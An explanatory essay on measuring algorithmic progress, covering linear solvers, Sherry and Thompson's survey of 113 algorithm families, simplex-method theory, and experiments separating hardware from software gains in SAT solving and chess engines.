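Solvers have reached the limit only for some equations. The Department of Energy report calls fast solvers such as multigrid more fragile than general-purpose methods, because they work well, or at all, only when the problem has a certain structure. They work best on regular grids with smoothly varying coefficients.

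Suppose instead that a material conducts heat 1,000 times better from left to right than from top to bottom. Averaging then smooths the error from left to right but leaves it jagged from top to bottom, and a coarser grid cannot represent a jagged error. So the program has to update whole lines of points together, or coarsen the grid in only one direction. Plasmas in a magnetic field have this kind of directional dependence, and in a 2003 chapter Jardin calls for special preconditioners to deal with it.

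In 2004, solving one type of linear system took 70 to 90 per cent of the computing time in simulations of the strong nuclear force. The system's coefficients were too irregular for standard multigrid. The solver could still be improved greatly, but researchers had recently gained far more from better approximations than from faster computers. Computing time grows as the seventh power of the grid's fineness, so an approximation that works with twice the spacing reduces it by a factor of 128.

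Once a method is close to optimal, operation counts also become a worse guide to running time. Many solvers are limited by how fast the computer can move data from memory, and the fusion codes of 2004 typically ran at 2 to 10 per cent of their machines' peak speed. Halving the multiplications may then save little time if the amount of data stays the same.

Even when there is a limit on how fast a given set of equations can be solved, researchers can speed up a simulation by reducing the number of unknowns or changing the equations. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated a methane flame with a fine grid only where the flame needed it, and rewrote the equations so that the program could skip the tiny time steps that sound waves would require. These changes cut the computation by a factor of 10,000 compared with a standard uniform-grid approach. The code ran at a small percentage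 of the machine's peak speed but still finished far sooner than a simpler code would have.

### Weak baselines in machine-learned solvers

Researchers can also solve these equations by training a neural network on many solved examples. The network then predicts the solution to a new problem without the usual iterations. Papers often report that such a network is many times faster than a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined such work on the equations of fluid flow in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, and found that many of the claimed speedups came from comparisons with weak baselines.

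The Poisson counts show how large this effect can be. Suppose a network solves the problem with n = 64 in a hundredth of the time that Gauss–Seidel takes. By those counts, multigrid would take about a five-hundredth of the Gauss–Seidel time, so the network would be roughly five times slower than a method from the 1980s.

The comparison can overstate the network's advantage further if the network is less accurate than the standard solver. Suppose its error is ten times as large. The standard formula's error is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so the standard solver could match the network's error with a spacing about 3.2 times as wide, which in three dimensions means about 1/32 as many points. Multigrid on this coarser grid would be about 160 times as fast as the network, even though the original comparison showed the network ahead by a factor of 100. A fair comparison also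 has to count training time, unless the user will solve enough similar problems to make it negligible.

McGreivy and Hakim add that reporting biases make the published record too optimistic, since researchers are less likely to publish results for a network that performs worse than a good conventional solver. Learned solvers have the most to offer on problems where no near-optimal method exists. The standard Poisson problem already has such methods, so a reported 1,000-fold speedup there is more likely to reflect a slow baseline than an advance.

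## Running-time improvements across 113 families of algorithms

Researchers can count operations for many problems besides the Poisson equation. Sherry and Thompson did so for 113 problems from across computer science, because they doubted that a 43-million-fold speedup on one linear program could represent algorithms in general. They measured progress by the worst-case operation counts that mathematicians can guarantee. For linear programming, those guarantees have had surprisingly little to do with how fast the software runs.

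### Which algorithms count

To avoid choosing problems by hand, Sherry and Thompson used the coursework of 20 leading universities to identify 11 subfields, from cryptography to robotics. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where available, for a total of 57. Each problem that a textbook discussed as important became an "algorithm family" if at least one research paper addressed it. They traced the history of these families through more than 1,137 papers. The average family has eight algorithms, while comparison sorting has 18.

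The 113 families include only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer. A new algorithm counts as an improvement if it lowers the worst-case asymptotic complexity, for instance from n² to n log n. The count excludes programs that only spread the same work over more processors, use less memory or run twice as fast because of better code. By this definition, the average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm.

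### From a complexity class to a yearly rate

Suppose a shop has a list of its daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. Computer scientists call this the maximum subarray problem. Ulf Grenander's first algorithm, from 1977, tries every pair of first and last days and adds up the profits and losses over that run. For a list of n days, there are on the order of n² pairs and up to n days to add for each, so the work grows as n³.

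Kadane's algorithm of 1982 goes through the list only once, so the work grows only in proportion to n. For each day, it works out the best total of any run ending on that day. This is the day's figure plus the previous day's best total, or the day's figure alone if the previous total was negative. For the figures 3, −5, 4, −1 and 2, these totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5. The best run is therefore the last three days, with a total of 5.

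To turn such a change into a speedup, Sherry and Thompson choose a problem size and divide the old operation count by the new one, ignoring constant factors. Here the ratio is n³/n, or n²:

- For a list of 1,000 days, the speedup is a million. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, this is 39 per cent a year.
- For a list of a million entries, the speedup is a trillion, or 93 per cent a year.

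By this measure, the whole gain came in the first five years. The improvement rate for families that began before 1940 counts only the years since then, so that a problem from ancient Greece doesn't get a rate close to zero simply because of its age.

Much larger speedups occur when a problem moves from exponential to polynomial time. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives the example of multiplying three matrices A, B and C, of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4. Computing the product takes 432 multiplications if A and B are multiplied first, but 280 if B and C are. The matrix chain problem is to find the order that needs the fewest multiplications for n matrices. With 100 matrices there are about 10⁵⁶ possible orders, too many for any computer to check. In 1973 Godbole showed how to build the best order for a long chain from the best orders for shorter ones, which takes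 roughly n³ steps, or about a million for 100 matrices.

Across the 110 families for which they could calculate rates, Sherry and Thompson found these results:

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The hardware rate comes from SPECint, a standard test of processor speed, for 1978 to 2017. In an earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson put the hardware gain since 1978 at a factor of 50,000, or about 32 per cent a year. The median family improves faster than that only when the input size n exceeds about a trillion. Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more therefore depends on how much data the user has. Some methods of training AI models show a similar dependence on scale.

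The families varied widely around these medians. Just under half improved little or not at all, even at the largest problem size, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, generally by moving from exponential to polynomial time. The median family is only just outside the group that barely improved, so the medians might have been close to zero if the textbooks had included a few more problems that never improved.

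### Rare steps and a slowdown since the 1970s

Processors became faster fairly steadily, but a single algorithm family typically goes decades without a gain and then improves enormously. Finding the best binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items, took exponential time until 1971. That year Donald Knuth reduced the time to n³, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n, which is still the best exact result. On average, an algorithm that takes n² operations has had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of being replaced by one that takes n.

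An average over many problems can look smooth even if progress on each one is uneven. Suppose each of 100 families becomes ten times faster once in 50 years, with two improving each year. Their geometric mean speed then rises by a steady 4.7 per cent a year, although most users see no change in most years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites this kind of pooling as one reason solver progress looks so steady. But pooling can't smooth out an improvement that helps most problems at once, as CPLEX 6.5 did.

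Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s, 34 per cent of the known families improved. By the 2010s, according to Liu, the share had fallen to 7 per cent. Sherry and Thompson suggest three possible reasons:

- Some algorithms are already optimal, so no better one exists.
- Researchers found the easier improvements first, and the remaining ones are harder to find or bring smaller gains.
- Researchers turned to approximate algorithms, though they may have done so because progress on exact ones had slowed.

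Liu, whose thesis Thompson supervised, tested the first explanation by looking for lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can do better than a certain rate. Sorting has a simple lower bound. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the number of remaining possible orders. Any method based on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows as n log n. Mergesort, a textbook method, already achieves this rate.

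Liu found that the best algorithm matches the lower bound for 64 per cent of the families, and that the gap is smaller than a factor of n for another 15 per cent. The 64 per cent includes NP-hard problems, for which most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Counting these problems as matches is generous, because a better exponential algorithm may still be possible. But among the 82 families with polynomial algorithms and polynomial lower bounds, 50 are optimal, or 61 per cent.

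Optimality probably explains only part of the slowdown. If 64 per cent of families are optimal, 36 per cent can still improve. Even if all the improvements of the 2010s occurred in that group, only about 19 per cent of it would have improved (7/36), compared with 34 per cent of all families in the 1970s, some of which must already have been optimal. The families that could still improve therefore did so less often than before, which fits the second explanation. Textbook problems have also been studied unusually thoroughly, as Liu notes, so less familiar problems may have more room to improve.

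### Linear programming under the worst-case measure

Linear programming is one of the 113 families, so we can compare this way of measuring progress with the timings of real codes. The simplex method does very badly by worst-case standards. Consider this small LP, based on a construction by Victor Klee and George Minty:

- maximize x₃
- subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- ¼x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − ¼x₁
- ¼x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − ¼x₂

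The feasible region is a slightly squashed cube with eight corners. There is a route along its edges that starts with all three variables at zero and visits every corner, with x₃ rising at each step:

0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16, 1.

The last corner, the optimum, is next to the first, so a single step could have reached it. But the simplex method only requires each step to improve the objective, and some pricing rules lead to very long routes. Each additional variable of the same kind doubles the number of corners, so with 50 variables, a route through every corner has about 10¹⁵ steps.

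In 1972 Klee and Minty proved that the simplex method can take exponentially many steps with Dantzig's original pricing rule. Researchers have since found bad examples for almost every major pricing rule, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). The paper adds that on practical linear programs the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and that this has been true since Dantzig's first version of the method.

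The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan adapted to linear programming in 1979, was the first LP algorithm guaranteed to run in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) large enough to contain every solution. If the centre is not a solution, the method finds a plane that cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid without removing any solutions. It then draws a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining part and repeats.

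According to Wright, each iteration of the ellipsoid method in m dimensions multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by about exp(−1/(2m)). The airline model LAU2 has 4,420 constraints, so the method would work in 4,420 dimensions and each iteration would reduce the volume by about 0.01 per cent. Narrowing the ellipsoid a millionfold in every direction would take about 540 million iterations, each updating a matrix with 19.5 million entries. At a billion operations a second, this would take about four months. The dual simplex method solved LAU2 in 273 seconds on a 1990s workstation.

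The ellipsoid method's worst case turned out to be typical, unlike the simplex method's. Princeton University's lecture slides *Linear Programming III* present the proof with the warning "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement."

Applied strictly, the survey's rules count only improvements to worst-case guarantees. By that standard, the main breakthrough in linear programming was the ellipsoid method of 1979, which made almost no one's linear programs faster to solve. The rules exclude LU factorization, presolve, steepest-edge pricing and the practical dual simplex method, which produced much of the 3,300-fold speedup that Bixby measured. The ellipsoid method did help indirectly, because it encouraged the search for polynomial methods that led to Karmarkar's algorithm and today's barrier codes.

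Even among barrier methods, theoretical bounds are a poor guide to speed. According to Wright, the most successful practical version is closest to methods whose iteration bound grows as n², and versions with a √n bound are somewhat slower in practice.

The survey also leaves out progress on problems that remain exponential. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because both would take impossibly long at the problem sizes they consider. But at n = 30, going from 2²ⁿ operations to 2ⁿ reduces the running time from about 37 years to one second on a machine that does a billion operations a second.

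Large instances can also be much easier than the worst case. The travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops, belongs to this exponential group, and exact algorithms for it can be impractical at 100 stops in the worst case. But researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 stops exactly, using 136 years of processor time and some analysis specific to that instance.

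"Little or no improvement" in nearly half the families therefore means that their worst-case guarantees hardly changed. For some of these families, running times hardly changed either, but the finding is not evidence that programs for all of them stayed equally slow.

### Explaining the speed of the simplex method

For almost every pricing rule, there are linear programs (LPs) that the simplex method solves slowly, yet users almost never encounter them. To explain this, mathematicians first studied LPs with random coefficients and proved that the simplex method solves them quickly on average. But real LPs look nothing like random ones, because most of their coefficients are zero and the rest follow patterns that come from the application.

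In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, which combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary first chooses the hardest possible LP. Random noise with standard deviation σ then slightly changes every coefficient in the constraints, and the number of steps the simplex method needs is averaged over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that this average is polynomial in the size of the LP and in 1/σ, so a small random change is likely to make a bad example much easier to solve.

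The first bound was far too high to predict actual running times. For d variables and n constraints, it grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. With 10 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is 10²⁸⁷ steps, leaving out constant factors, for an LP that has at most about 10¹³ corners. After several improvements, Bach and Huiberts reached a bound of σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4), which gives about 80,000 steps for the same LP. They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on σ than this.

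Hardly any of the drop from 10²⁸⁷ to 80,000 made LP software faster. Researchers found better proofs and designed variants of the simplex method that are easier to analyse, but commercial codes don't rely on the pricing rule that these proofs use.

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) questions whether smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's speed in practice at all. In most practical linear programs, less than 0.1 per cent of the coefficients are non-zero, but the noise that smoothed analysis adds makes all of them non-zero. If only the existing non-zero coefficients receive noise, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on versions of the Klee–Minty example under one well-known pricing rule. The theory also gives better guarantees with more noise, whereas solver manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

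Users also cannot treat real coefficients as if they contained independent random errors. In a test problem called PILOT4, changing the coefficients of one constraint by as little as 0.1 per cent makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150 per cent on average, so the coefficients must be related to each other even though they look arbitrary.

As an alternative, Bach and colleagues read textbooks on implementation, solver manuals and source code, and interviewed developers before choosing their assumptions. They found that real solvers differ from the textbook simplex method in several ways. For example, a solver accepts a solution that misses a constraint by a tiny tolerance, and it may shift the constraint limits by small random amounts. Assuming these features and sensibly scaled data, they proved that the expected running time is polynomial.

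This explanation seems better because it starts from what the codes do. It also suggests that speed depends on details that most theorists had treated as mere engineering. A survey of published worst-case bounds cannot capture those details.

### Algorithms with impractically large constants

Worst-case bounds can also overstate progress. The usual way to multiply two N × N matrices takes about N³ multiplications. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method in which the number of multiplications grows only as about N^2.376. If we ignore constant factors, their method should be about 74 times as fast for N = 1,000 and about 640 times as fast for N = 31,600, a matrix with a billion entries.

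As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented this method or its successors, because the constant factors are enormous. If the constant were 10,000 times that of the ordinary method, the new method would be about 135 times slower at N = 1,000 and would break even only at about N = 2.6 million. Some gains in other families have the same weakness. For one version of the problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, a later study by Thompson's group includes only one exact algorithm below n³, and it relies on fast matrix multiplication.

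Sherry and Thompson checked whether such cases are common. Only 11 per cent of the papers give the number of steps their algorithms take, so they worked it out from published descriptions where they could, which covered the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families. Counting sort, for example, runs through its data in four loops and takes 4n steps, which becomes n when the constant is dropped. At n = 1 million, including the constants made almost no difference to the improvement.

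This is good evidence for the typical family, but the missing 35 per cent may be worse, because the most complicated algorithms are the hardest to count and the most likely to have large constants, as the researchers point out. Constants can also shrink a gain without making the new method useless, as they did for multigrid on the Poisson equation.

### Memory, parallel and approximate algorithms

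Thompson's group has since studied several kinds of progress that the first survey excluded. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined the working memory that algorithms need beyond their input and output. It covered more than 800 algorithms in 118 families, slightly extending the original list. Nearly 80 per cent of the families have seen no asymptotic improvement in memory use since their first algorithm, partly because there was less to gain. In 84 per cent of the families, the working memory needed now grows no faster than the input.

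Where memory use did improve, it usually improved faster than hardware. Rome and colleagues estimate that access to main memory has sped up by only about 3 per cent a year since 2000, and the improvements in these families outpaced that at every problem size they tested. In 17 per cent of families, no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, so users have to choose which to save. A survey of running times alone would count the faster algorithm as an improvement even if it needs more memory than the user has.

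Parallel algorithms divide the work among multiple processors. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had improvements in their parallel algorithms than in their sequential ones. Some of the decline in sequential progress may therefore reflect a shift in research toward parallel algorithms. But parallel algorithms do not reduce the total amount of computation, and the number of processors limits the speedup to around 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and about a million times on a supercomputer.

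Approximate algorithms can bring much larger gains. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, describe a travelling-salesman algorithm that takes on the order of n³ steps, guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes. For between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems they list, allowing some error reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial.

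Most other problems gain nothing from approximation. Of the 118 families, 60 have no approximate algorithms, in some cases because the answer is yes or no and can't be approximated. Approximation has made about a fifth of the families significantly faster asymptotically, but 85 to 90 per cent show no noticeable speedup at the problem sizes Li and colleagues tested, from a thousand to a billion.

In each decade since the 1970s, approximation has improved about 8 to 12 per cent of the problems. This share stayed roughly level while progress on exact algorithms slowed sharply, which gives little support to the idea that approximation drew researchers away from exact methods.

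## Separating software gains from hardware gains

Operation counts don't depend on the machine, and most timings of old solvers compared them on the same machine. But users usually got better software and a faster machine together. A researcher can find out how much each contributed by running the old and new software on both the old and new machines.

### Four running times instead of three

In the earlier example, an old program took 1,000 seconds on an old machine and 50 on a new one, and a new program took 1 second on the new machine. Suppose someone also runs the new program on the old machine, and it takes 100 seconds:

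| | Old machine | New machine | Hardware speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 s | 50 s | 20 |
| New program | 100 s | 1 s | 100 |
| Algorithmic speedup | 10 | 50 | |

The total speedup is still 1,000, but there are now two correct ways to divide it. If the user buys the machine first, hardware contributes a factor of 20 and software a factor of 50. If the user gets the program first, software contributes 10 and hardware 100. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of speed counts equally, software's share is 57 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

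They differ because the new program gains more from the new machine than the old program does. We can measure this with an interaction factor:

interaction factor = algorithmic speedup on the new machine ÷ algorithmic speedup on the old machine.

The interaction factor here is 5, whether calculated from the software speedups (50/10) or the hardware speedups (100/20). The total speedup is 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000, and the user gets the factor of 5 only by having both the new program and the new machine. If the new program had taken 5 seconds on the new machine, the interaction factor would have been 1 and there would have been only one way to split the total. Averaging the two orders gives software a share of 45 per cent, but dividing the joint gain equally is only a convention.

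Interactions are common because old code can use only some hardware improvements. According to Koch and colleagues, higher clock speeds and faster memory help even a program from 2001. New processor instructions help only after someone recompiles the program, and extra cores help only after developers substantially redesign it. The interaction factor can also be below 1, for example when a new solver finishes an integer program at the root node, so extra cores don't help.

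Koch and colleagues could not fill in the whole table, because new solvers do not run on the old computers. Their hardware factor of 20 comes from old code, while their algorithmic factors come from runs on a modern machine. Multiplying the two counts any gain that depends on having both new code and new hardware as algorithmic. Bixby's re-runs of old CPLEX versions on newer computers do the same.

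### Satisfiability solvers on machines from 1999 and 2019

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider measured all four combinations of old and new software and hardware for Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Suppose Ann or Ben must work on Monday, Carla must work if Ann does, and Ben and Carla cannot both work. A roster of Ann and Carla meets all three conditions. With n people there are 2ⁿ possible rosters, so large problems need a clever search.

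Solvers of the early 1990s fixed one value at a time, worked out what followed, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. From the late 1990s, a new type of solver also identified which choices had caused the contradiction and added a condition that ruled out that combination in the rest of the search.

The researchers chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, all of the newer type. They ran them on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances:

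| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers, virtual best | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers, virtual best | 124 | 198 |

For the virtual best of each group, new hardware alone and new software alone each add 37 instances to the original 87. Together they add 111, so the remaining 37, a third of the gain, needed both.

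This even split depends partly on counting solved instances. Suppose three instances would take 8,000, 80,000 and 80,000 seconds, and that better hardware and better software each make the solver ten times faster. With a limit of 900 seconds, the solver finishes one instance with either improvement alone, but all three with both. The count shows an interaction even though the speedups simply multiply. The real test set may have the same problem, because its compilers deliberately chose many instances of medium difficulty. The count also has little room to rise, since the best new solvers finished 198 of 200 instances on the new machine.

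Results for individual solvers show more clearly that hardware and software gains interact. Moving from the old machine to the new one let siege solve 56 more instances but Grasp only 3 more, so the gain from hardware varies even among old solvers. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best of the new solvers on the new machine and the worst of them on the old one. The researchers had no good explanation, but they suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

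The paper concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. This is true for individual solvers, since the new ones solved an average of 94 instances on the old machine and the old ones solved 80 on the new machine. But the virtual best solvers tied at 124, and a tie is the fairer summary for a user who can choose a solver for each problem.

The choice of test also limited what either side could gain. Many recent competition instances were too large for the old computer, and the researchers excluded parallel solvers because the old machine couldn't use them. They were also limited to old solvers that had survived. The source code of siege appears to be lost, and BerkMin, another strong solver of the period, no longer ran on a modern operating system. Both old and new solvers ran on modern operating systems, and those with surviving source code were built with modern compilers,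 so even the "old" runs used some modern software.

### Modern chess engines on slow machines

Chess engines are easier to compare across decades because games provide a common scale. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

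In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess engine, Stockfish 8, would have played on old computers. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions the engine could search, and estimated that it would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 points on an ordinary 100 MHz processor from 1994. To beat Kasparov in 1997, IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

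The method needs a reliable way to convert search speed into a date. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used measurements of Stockfish on actual old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the estimated year in which Stockfish would have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs of the time didn't reach his level on home computers until about 2006, so the modern engine was roughly ten years ahead.

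Hippke repeatedly halved the thinking time and let the faster version play the slower one. Every third step of the results shows what an eightfold slower machine would cost:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Loss from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

Making a machine eight times faster therefore adds 813 Elo points at the slow end and 62 at the fast end, so hardware's share of chess progress, measured in Elo, must depend on the years studied. The slow end is also the least certain, because Hippke kept the memory constant and Stockfish needed recompiling for the oldest processors.

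These tests cover new software on old machines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also asked for tests of old software on new machines, and offered a prize of up to $10,000. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he distinguished between better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring the least computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on old hardware, and the least an old engine needs to beat a new engine running on new hardware. Comparing the two results would show how much of the software gain came from adaptation to bigger computers, a form of interaction between software and hardware.

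The opposite case, running old software on new hardware, is hard to measure if the engines differ too much in strength. Hippke ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern computer, and it lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much.

Hippke therefore compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes software's share of the combined gain about 62 per cent.

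Hippke instead attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the gain to algorithms, because running Stockfish 3 on a machine eight times faster raised its rating by only 189 points. The versions are 379 points apart in a public rating list and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, where they play each other. But these gaps appear to compare the versions at equal computing power, so the 189 points should be added to them. Software's share would then be 379/(379 + 189), or 67 per cent, using the public list, and 77 per cent using the team's tests.

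There are two further reasons for caution. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less. Also, since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network trained on modern computers, so part of the "software" gain came from earlier computation. Christiano had asked testers to exclude knowledge gained this way, or at least measure its effect, if producing it took more computing power than the old engine's developers could have afforded.

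Engines that rely more heavily on neural networks depend more on hardware. Hippke found that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow processors, and some networks may be too large to run on old computers.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Without crossed runs, such estimates can't separate the contribution of the hardware from that of software written to exploit it. Only values near the lower end of the range are compatible with Hippke's results.

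### Grace's six domains

Grace made the first collection of such evidence with AI in view, seven years before the SAT experiment. Her 2013 report covers satisfiability, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and she calls it "a collection of first glances". Its main estimates outside optimization and machine learning are:

| Domain | Progress | Hardware's part |
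|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability contests | 5–15% a year | Nearly constant hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Varies by application | About half |

Overall, she put algorithmic gains at 50 to 100 per cent of hardware gains, which means that algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the combined progress. The research group AI Impacts repeated the range in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) but added "with low confidence".

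For many domains, Grace had to estimate the software gain by subtracting a rough figure for the hardware gain from the total. In chess, by one estimate, an engine can search one move deeper on a machine six times as fast. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson found that each extra level of search added about 200 rating points for engines rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. Two authors claimed that 200 points per level also explained progress from 1978 to 1989, but Grace objected that this would leave almost no progress to attribute to software.

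Subtracting the hardware effect from the total gain also assigns the joint gain to either hardware or software. If a researcher measures the hardware effect on an old engine, the remainder includes the joint gain, which makes software look more important. Measuring it on a new engine counts the joint gain as part of the hardware effect instead. A range as wide as 50 to 100 per cent may contain both kinds of error, though better data would not necessarily have given a single number.

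A jump in the Swedish computer chess ratings in 2008 shows how hard it can be to separate software gains from hardware gains. The Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to faster computers with four times as many cores, and at about the same time a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists kept their hardware unchanged and showed a jump roughly 120 points smaller. That difference matches the average gain of the programs that moved to the new computers. Without the other lists, nobody could have separated the two causes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later found that the jump equaled about four years of earlier progress, and that no jump between 1984 and 2018 equaled more than ten years of progress.

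For factoring, even a rough split was impossible. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but with no limit on computing time. Between 1990 and 2010, the processor time behind each record grew about ten-thousandfold, even after adjusting for faster processors. The records therefore reflect more computing time as well as better algorithms and machines. A useful measure would be how large a number could be factored in a fixed amount of computing time, year by year.

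### Contests and retrospective surveys

Grace's satisfiability data come from public contests in 2007, 2009 and 2011. She compared 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive contests, using the fastest solver for each. On average, solving time fell by 35 per cent over two years, or 19 per cent a year, which is a speed gain of about 24 per cent a year. Instances that had taken under a second improved by 9 per cent a year, and those over 100 seconds by 24 per cent.

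Some of her other averages are also above the 5–15 per cent in her summary. Fairly easy random instances took 12 per cent less time each year, and fairly hard ones took 29 per cent less. For 2007 to 2009 alone, the three figures were 13, 6 and 23 per cent. These earlier figures fit the summary better. They are also more reliable, because the hardware changed before the 2011 contest.

Retrospective surveys show much faster progress. João Marques-Silva, who works on satisfiability solvers, collected historical solving times for a few instances. One instance took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a 180,000-fold speedup in seven years, or more than 450 per cent a year, though it isn't clear what hardware he used.

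He had selected the instances to illustrate fast progress, and this kind of selection can show a large speedup even when the solver has barely improved. Suppose a new solver is no better on average, but runs half the instances ten times faster and the other half ten times slower. A survey of instances that "used to be hard" would contain mostly the first half and show a nearly tenfold gain. Solver times do vary this much in some cases, as the tests with reordered constraints showed. Organizers can avoid this bias by choosing the instances before anyone knows the results.

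However, Grace's contest figures are probably too low. She divided each later time by the earlier one, so if solvers had finished an instance quickly by luck in the first contest, they seemed to have become worse at it. She also excluded from her averages the instances that went from unsolved to solved, which may be the largest gains. Organizers may have reused the instances they expected to stay moderately difficult and left out those that new solvers had made trivial.

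The two records also cover different periods. Marques-Silva's largest speedups date from the 1990s, when solvers began to learn from contradictions, so some of the slowdown by 2007 may be real. One of his instances, c6288, remained unsolved throughout. Grace recommends giving more weight to contests and to problems researchers singled out before the progress happened. This is sensible for estimating a typical rate, if one also counts newly solved problems.

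The choice of field can introduce the same bias. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is a poor guide because an unusually long, steady record is a sign of slow progress. Fields in which one discovery solved the problem have no forty-year series to study.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

Old SAT and chess programs could run on the new machines and gained something from them, but the established methods for linear programs gained almost nothing from graphics processors (GPUs). Huang and colleagues explain that a GPU has thousands of cores but is fast only when many of them carry out the same instruction on different data. Simplex and barrier codes spend much of their time factorizing sparse matrices, an irregular task in which many steps depend on earlier ones. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, and Gurobi still described them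 as unsuitable in 2023.

The method that made GPUs useful, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), avoids factorization. For an LP in standard form (Ax = b, x ≥ 0), it improves a plan x and a set of prices y together. The target is a point at which

cᵀx + yᵀ(b − Ax)

is as low as possible in x and as high as possible in y. Each iteration consists of two updates:

- x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))
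- y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

The vector c − Aᵀy holds the reduced costs at the current prices. The x update therefore increases every variable with a negative reduced cost and decreases those with a positive one, but never below zero. The y update raises the price of any requirement that the plan fails to meet and lowers the price of any that it exceeds. The y update uses 2x_new − x, which extrapolates one step beyond x_new, because with x_new or x alone the plan and prices might circle forever. The step sizes τ and σ must satisfy τσ‖A‖² < 1, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

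In the delivery problem the requirements are inequalities, so the prices must also stay at or above zero. With τ = 0.005 and σ = 10, starting from zero, the first four iterations are:

| Iteration | Vans | Lorries | Price per chilled place | Price per dry place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | €60 | €90 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | €118 | €179 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.78 | €118.50 | €200.50 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.88 | €78.75 | €166.25 |

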